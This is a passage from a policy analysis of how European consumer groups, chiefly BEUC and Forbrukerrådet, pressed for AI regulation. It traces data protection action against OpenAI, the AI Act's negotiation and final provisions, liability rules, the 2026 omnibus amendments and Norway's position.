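The consumer authorities took little visible action. The European Commission's review of the CPC network's work, *2022-2023 biennial overview of actions carried out by national authorities* (2024), acknowledged BEUC's April letter, the June calls and Forbrukerrådet's report. The only outcome it recorded was that the authorities agreed generative AI "requires further assessment". It did not mention an investigation of OpenAI.

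The network does not have to act on alerts from outside organisations, but it often does. In 2023, after BEUC reported a common fault in Nintendo's game controllers, the authorities secured free repairs for consumers. BEUC's letter on chatbots may have been harder to turn into a case because it asked authorities to explore a whole technology rather than an identifiable defect in one company's product. The letter to the Consumer Safety Network has no apparent public result either.

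Data protection authorities did much more, but they had largely started on their own. The Italian authority, the Garante, began its ChatGPT case on 30 March, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*. BEUC made its first call the same day, so the Garante is very unlikely to have been responding to it. By the next day, the Garante had restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy.

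Other authorities soon followed. On 13 April the French authority announced a review of five complaints, one of them from a member of parliament, and the Spanish authority opened an investigation on its own initiative, as Blocman reported in *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (2023). At the same time, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, set up a task force to exchange information and coordinate possible enforcement. BEUC's public call may have added to the pressure, but it is not among the recorded reasons for the French and Spanish actions. The task force was in a sense an EU-level response, but it did not itself take action against OpenAI, so it does little to refute Härting.

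Italy's Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet demands that included age checks and a way for people to correct their data. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after adding a new privacy notice, age requirements and ways to request deletion or opt out of having personal data used for training. Forbrukerrådet doubted that these changes were enough. People who did not know that OpenAI had used their data had no reason to opt out, and OpenAI warned that it might be unable to correct false information about someone.

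The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million, ABC News reported in December 2024 (*Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Garante alleged that OpenAI had failed to notify it of a data breach on 20 March 2023, and had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it started using personal data. The other allegations concerned the privacy policy, the lack of age checks and an information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

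The court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It decided the case almost entirely on procedural grounds, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine* (2026). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, and the court held that the Garante lost its jurisdiction at that point. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

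This outcome shows a weakness in relying on existing law. The GDPR was probably the law that applied most clearly to ChatGPT, and the Garante had acted within days of the data breach, yet three years later its fine had been annulled. The Garante still pursued other chatbots. In July 2026 it fined the company behind Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, €158,000 for failings that included poor information and weak protection of minors. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* (2026), the Garante also opened that investigation on its own initiative, so it is not evidence that the 2023 calls succeeded.

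In the United States, the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI's data practices and ChatGPT's false statements by October 2023. The investigation came after the complaint that had prompted BEUC's first call, but the timing alone does not prove that the complaint caused it.

### Two drafts for generative AI

Parliament and the Council agreed that the Commission's draft needed rules for models with many uses, but they took different approaches. The Council wrote rules for "general purpose AI systems", meaning systems that their provider intends to perform generally applicable functions such as answering questions, translating or generating video. Such a system would be subject to high-risk obligations if it could serve as a high-risk system or as part of one.

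A provider could avoid these obligations by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. OpenAI, for example, might have stated that nobody could use its model to score borrowers or screen job applicants. In Forbrukerrådet's view, almost no provider of generative AI could qualify for the exemption if good faith meant being sure that nobody would use the system in those ways, but if it required much less, companies could escape the rules with a meaningless disclaimer. The text did not make clear which reading was right, so it was uncertain whether the Council's rules would have much effect on ChatGPT.

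Parliament focused on the underlying model instead of its possible uses. It defined a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Every provider would have to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and the rule of law. Providers would also have to manage their data properly, document the model and meet standards for performance and energy efficiency. These duties would apply whether the model was open or closed, and whether the provider offered it on its own or inside another product.

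Providers of generative AI models would also have to be transparent, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used for training. They could not avoid these duties by disclaiming high-risk uses. Parliament's position was much closer to what BEUC and Forbrukerrådet wanted, although it did not include Forbrukerrådet's idea of a general restriction on human-like features.

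### BEUC against rules that depend on size or use

By autumn the negotiators were considering a weaker text than Parliament's. On 2 October, Pachl and her colleague Maryant Fernandez wrote to policymakers, asking them to follow Parliament and regulate all generative AI (BEUC, *AI Act*, 2023). If the rules applied only to high-risk uses, they argued, the Act would hardly regulate ChatGPT or Replika. This was a strong point, because a chatbot that made a lonely person emotionally dependent on it would not normally fall under any use on the high-risk list.

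They also objected to limiting the rules to the largest technology companies, because harm from a chatbot is no less serious when its developer is small, and OpenAI itself had been little known until recently. On 23 October, the day before another round of talks, BEUC responded to leaked negotiating documents in *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023). It thought the proposed method for deciding which obligations applied to which systems was complicated and unclear, and feared that smaller companies would face only weak transparency requirements. Pachl warned that the EU would not get a second chance.

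There is a reasonable case for tiers. A fault in a model with millions of users can do more damage than the same fault in one with a few hundred, and a small developer may be unable to afford the documentation and testing that a large company can. Authorities with few technical experts also have to choose where to begin. BEUC's argument shows that small companies should not be exempt from basic protections, but not that every company should have identical duties. It is more convincing as an objection to tiers based on company size, since a small company can release a powerful model. The final Act kept tiers but tied the heavier duties to the model's capabilities.

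Others questioned whether the Act should regulate the models themselves. Some scholars whom Forbrukerrådet cited thought generative AI fitted poorly into a system based on the risk of particular uses, and preferred targeted measures such as monitoring for wider risks. Forbrukerrådet replied that developers had to reduce many of the risks while building a model, because it could be too late once the product was on sale. In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy jointly argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying models to codes of conduct. Their approach would have put much of the burden on the companies that used the models, including those with no access to the training data.

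## What the final Act gave consumers

### The negotiations of 2023

The trilogues began in June 2023, as soon as Parliament adopted its position. On 25 July, BEUC published recommendations for the negotiators in *AI and Generative AI* (2023). According to Mangin in *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament’s approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*, BEUC preferred Parliament's text to the Council's on most points, including the list of high-risk uses, individual rights and generative AI. Both texts let people complain to an authority, but only Parliament's added a right to an explanation, collective redress and a way to take an authority that failed to act to court.

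The exception was the classification of high-risk systems. The Commission's draft automatically treated every use listed in Annex III as high-risk. Parliament and the Council had each added a filter to Article 6 that would exempt some listed systems, and BEUC wanted the Commission's wording restored. In its letter of 2 October, BEUC argued that the filter would let developers decide for themselves whether the rules applied to them, giving the less scrupulous an advantage over those who complied. More than 100 civil society organisations had made the same case in an open letter. The demand was hard to win because Parliament and the Council had already accepted some kind of filter.

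The letter also regretted that neither side would ban consumer uses of emotion recognition, and asked the negotiators at least to classify the technology as high-risk. It then listed five rights from Parliament's text:

- to complain to a national authority
- to seek collective redress
- to know that a high-risk system is in use
- to have a decision explained
- to go to court against an authority that fails to do its job

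BEUC had asked for more in 2021 than it did in the letter, which did not mention a right to object to a decision and mentioned compensation only as something consumers could seek collectively. By then, BEUC was mostly defending what Parliament had already adopted. Four of the five rights survived in the final Act, some in a weaker form, but the right to take an authority to court did not.

The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. BEUC's *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023), published the same day, called the result "underwhelming". BEUC welcomed the ban on social scoring, the right to complain and collective redress. It objected that emotion recognition remained legal, that toys and virtual assistants with AI were largely unregulated, and that nobody outside the companies had to audit the models behind products such as ChatGPT. BEUC's Ursula Pachl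 was more positive when Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024. She is quoted in EUbusiness' *EU Parliament adopts landmark AI law* (2024) as saying that the EU was "rightfully making clear" that AI needs guardrails. The Council approved the Act on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

| BEUC's demand | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count financial harm in the bans on manipulation | No | Yes, if significant | Yes, if significant (Article 5(1)(a)–(b)) |
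| Ban social scoring by companies | No | Yes | Yes (Article 5(1)(c)) |
| Ban emotion recognition | No | In policing, border control, work and education | In work and education; elsewhere high-risk (Article 5(1)(f), Annex III) |
| Make all listed uses high-risk automatically | Yes | No; authorities could reject an exemption | No; providers exempt themselves (Article 6(3)) |
| Make insurance high-risk | No | Eligibility for life and health cover | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover (Annex III) |
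| Tell people a high-risk system is in use | No | Yes | Yes, for decisions about them (Article 26(11)) |
| Right to complain | No | Yes | Yes (Article 85) |
| Right to an explanation | No | Yes | Yes, but narrower (Article 86) |
| Collective redress | No | Yes | Yes (Article 110) |
| Right to object and have a human step in | No | No | No |
| Individual right to compensation | No | No | No |
| Basic principles for all AI | No | Companies must make their best efforts | Only in the preamble |
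| Rules for all generative models | No | Yes | Basic duties for most, more for the most capable (Articles 51–55) |

### Manipulation and vulnerability

The final Act's ban on manipulative AI now covers financial harm. Article 5(1)(a) bans manipulative AI that impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they would not otherwise have made, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The article does not define significant harm, but recital 29 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) includes sufficiently important effects on a person's financial interests, although a recital cannot create a rule by itself. Parliament introduced the change. The Council's version had covered only physical and psychological harm.

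The Act also largely removes the need to prove intent. A practice can fall under the ban if distorting behaviour is either its objective or its effect, and under the recital nobody needs to have intended the harm. The Act still uses the phrase "purposefully manipulative", which might have brought back the need to prove intent. But according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, a system can be manipulative even if its maker did not plan it, for example because it picked up the techniques from its training data. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree.

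BEUC also got most of what it wanted on hidden techniques. The ban still covers subliminal techniques, but now extends to manipulative and deceptive ones that people can see. According to the recital, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself manipulation.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability in Article 5(1)(b) expanded less. It covers age, disability and "a specific social or economic situation", such as extreme poverty. Parliament had also wanted to include known or predicted personality traits, which would have helped in a case against the betting app that sends offers to addicted customers. Under the final text, a regulator could count those customers' losses as harm and would not have to prove what the operator intended. It would still have to show that the addiction is a disability, or perhaps rely on the customers' debts, since the European Commission accepts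 that being over-indebted can be a relevant economic situation. BEUC's request to cover grief and emotional distress failed here because the Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness and similar states that anyone may experience, although exploiting them may fall under the ban on manipulation.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. How much the word "significant" excludes from the bans is therefore still a matter of interpretation.

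### Social scoring and the refused flat

One of BEUC's hypothetical cases from 2022 shows how much the wording on social scoring changed. Imanol, from France, wants to rent a flat in Rome for a weekend. The rental platform uses AI to examine his social media and other online activity, concludes that he is likely to hold a party, and gives him a low score. He cannot book the flat, although it suits him and he can afford it.

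Under the 2021 draft of the Act, the platform would have had no duties in scoring him. The ban covered only scoring by public authorities or on their behalf, and the platform is a private company. Holiday rentals were not on the high-risk list either.

The final ban applies to anyone. It covers scores that evaluate people over a certain period, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. A review of Imanol's past posts that predicts how he will behave probably qualifies, though the platform might argue that a single check before a booking is not an evaluation over a period. The score must also lead to bad treatment that is either unrelated to the context the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate. Imanol wrote his posts for friends, not landlords, and losing a booking over a guess about a party looks disproportionate.

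The platform's best defence is that owners have a legitimate interest in avoiding damage. The preamble protects lawful evaluations made for a specific purpose, and a platform that relied on complaints from a guest's previous hosts would have a much stronger case. But the practice BEUC describes is probably illegal, and the fine could reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

Imanol himself gains less. He can complain to an authority, but the AI Act gives him no right to an explanation, because that right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The Act also doesn't entitle him to compensation or to the flat. He would have to rely on data protection law or national law for those.

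### High-risk systems: emotions, insurance and the filter

On emotion recognition, BEUC got the fallback it had asked for in October. The Act bans the technology in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifies its other uses as high-risk. A shop may still use it to infer customers' emotions from their faces, but the provider must meet the requirements for high-risk systems and the shop must tell them it is doing so. The negotiators also partly closed the loophole in the 2021 definition, since biometric data no longer has to be capable of identifying someone. The guidelines treat the way a person types as biometric data, but not what they write, so software that infers sadness from the text of a chat message remains outside the rules on emotion recognition.

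Annex III covers only life and health insurance, so Pachl's statement in December 2023 that insurance using AI would be high-risk was too broad. In another of BEUC's cases, Barbara, from the Netherlands, gets a higher quote for car insurance because she lives in a poor neighbourhood. The system that set her quote is not high-risk under the final Act, and neither are those behind the Dutch home insurance premiums that BEUC had complained about. For life and health insurance, the Act covers pricing, as the Council's version did. Parliament's position was narrower and mentioned eligibility but not pricing.

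The filter survived too, with limits. A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, if the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result
- prepares for an assessment

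Software that sorts loan applications by date could qualify for the exemption from the Act's high-risk rules, but a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically uses personal data to evaluate them, never can. This limit protects consumers in the cases BEUC cared about most, because it is hard to score a borrower or price someone's health insurance without profiling.

BEUC's objection to the procedure was stronger. Parliament's version would have required a provider to notify an authority and given the authority three months to object. Under the Act, the provider writes down its reasons, registers the system in an EU database and goes ahead. An authority can later overrule the provider, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules, but it first has to discover the error. The line between preparing a decision and influencing it is also unclear, and the Commission was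 still consulting on its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in July 2026.

### What an individual can do

Under Article 26(11), a bank that uses a high-risk AI system to decide on loans must tell applicants that it does. Without that notice, an applicant who is turned down might never think to use the other rights.

Article 86 then lets the applicant ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the applicant considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Parliament's version had also listed harm to socio-economic well-being, which would have suited consumers better, and entitled people to learn about the input data.

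BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) counts Article 86 as a success for BEUC's lobbying, which had sought such a right since 2021. The paper argues that an explanation must include the specific data used, so that people can spot a breach and complain. That is a sensible reading of "meaningful", but a bank could answer that the negotiators removed the reference to input data.

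The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide it. In a case about a woman who was refused a phone contract because of a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the GDPR already gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, Article 86 is therefore likely to have limited practical effect. The article matters most when a person makes the final decision with the help of AI, since the GDPR right may not apply there.

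Anyone who suspects a breach can complain under Article 85, without having to show that it affected them. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. The final text is close to the wording proposed by the Council of the EU. Parliament would have required authorities to tell complainants about the outcome, and BEUC had wanted a complaint to be enough to open an investigation.

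Article 110 adds the Act to the list of laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive, as BEUC had asked. A consumer organisation can now go to court to stop a breach that harms many people, such as the credit bureau's bad data in the case of Felix. Compensation for those people is less certain, because the directive provides a procedure for collective claims but neither it nor the AI Act creates a right to damages. The organisation would need to find that right in another law.

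### Chatbots and general-purpose models

Article 50 keeps the 2021 draft's rule that people must be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, and adds that providers of generative AI must mark its output in a machine-readable way. Neither duty would stop a companion chatbot from telling a lonely user it loves them, as long as the user knows it is software. The Act leaves out Forbrukerrådet's proposed limits on simulated emotion, so to stop this a regulator would have to show manipulation and significant harm.

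Providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including testing, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, regardless of the company's size.

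This addresses BEUC's objection that harmful models can come from small firms. The basic duties also apply whether or not anyone uses the model for a high-risk purpose. But only providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce risks, a duty Parliament wanted for every foundation model. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which is weaker than the routine outside audits that BEUC and Forbrukerrådet wanted.

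### Liability

Consumers harmed by AI were supposed to get compensation through other laws. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people sue over such harm. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

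The revised Product Liability Directive did become law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. If the four-year-old whose home assistant dares her to touch a socket were hurt, her parents could use the directive. Imanol, Barbara and Felix could not, because their losses are purely economic.

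### The omnibus of 2026

The EU amended the Act before most of it applied. Negotiators agreed on the amendments, known as the "AI omnibus", on 7 May 2026, and they entered into force on 27 July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation postpones the main rules for systems on the Annex III list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as toys and medical devices to 2 August 2028.

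The legislators gave mostly practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late, and so were many national authorities. They argued that applying the rules anyway would have raised costs and that the changes would not lower the level of protection. The point about standards is a good one, since a provider cannot easily prove that it meets requirements nobody has turned into tests. But a delay does lower protection while it lasts. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) noted that people would face AI in credit scoring and insurance without the promised safeguards for longer.

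Some of those safeguards may never apply to existing systems. Except for systems for public authorities, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep using a credit-scoring system from 2027 for years without complying.

The delay also affects individual rights unevenly. The duty to tell people about a high-risk system has been postponed, while the rights to complain and to an explanation have applied since 2 August 2026. But the article that defines which systems are high-risk has also been postponed, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027. Collective actions are already possible, but only over rules that already apply, such as the bans.

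BEUC won a partial victory on the filter. The Commission had proposed that providers who exempt their systems no longer have to register them. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) objected that outsiders would then be unable to see how often companies used the exemption. Parliament and the Council kept registration but removed the short summary of the provider's reasons. The public can therefore see which exemption a company claims, but not why it thinks it qualifies.

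BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) also criticised moving machinery out of the Act's main rules. Whether this leaves a gap depends on how well the Commission writes equivalent requirements into machinery law, which it must do by August 2028. Parliament's earlier position would have gone further. BEUC's *Narrowed AI Act scope risks fragmentation and leaves major consumer risks unaddressed* (2026) warned that it could have taken toys, smartwatches and medical devices out of the main rules. The final text kept toys and medical devices in.

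The omnibus added protection in one area by extending the bans in Article 5, from 2 December 2026, to AI that generates child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban followed a scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok. It covers systems built for this purpose, and systems where such material is a reasonably foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. In 2021, BEUC had asked for a test of foreseeable misuse in the bans on manipulation, but the Act did not include one there.

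### Norway

Norwegians get these rights only once the Act is part of the EEA Agreement and Norwegian law. The government consulted on a draft AI law in 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Norway* records the data protection authority's reply on 29 September.

In its own reply, Forbrukerrådet asked the Norwegian government to ban remote biometric identification. This would go further than the final Act, which restricts live face recognition by police but only classes its use by companies as high-risk. The EU had already refused BEUC's demand for a ban on private use. Norway has less freedom over the timetable, because the omnibus is also meant for the EEA and would delay the rules there too.
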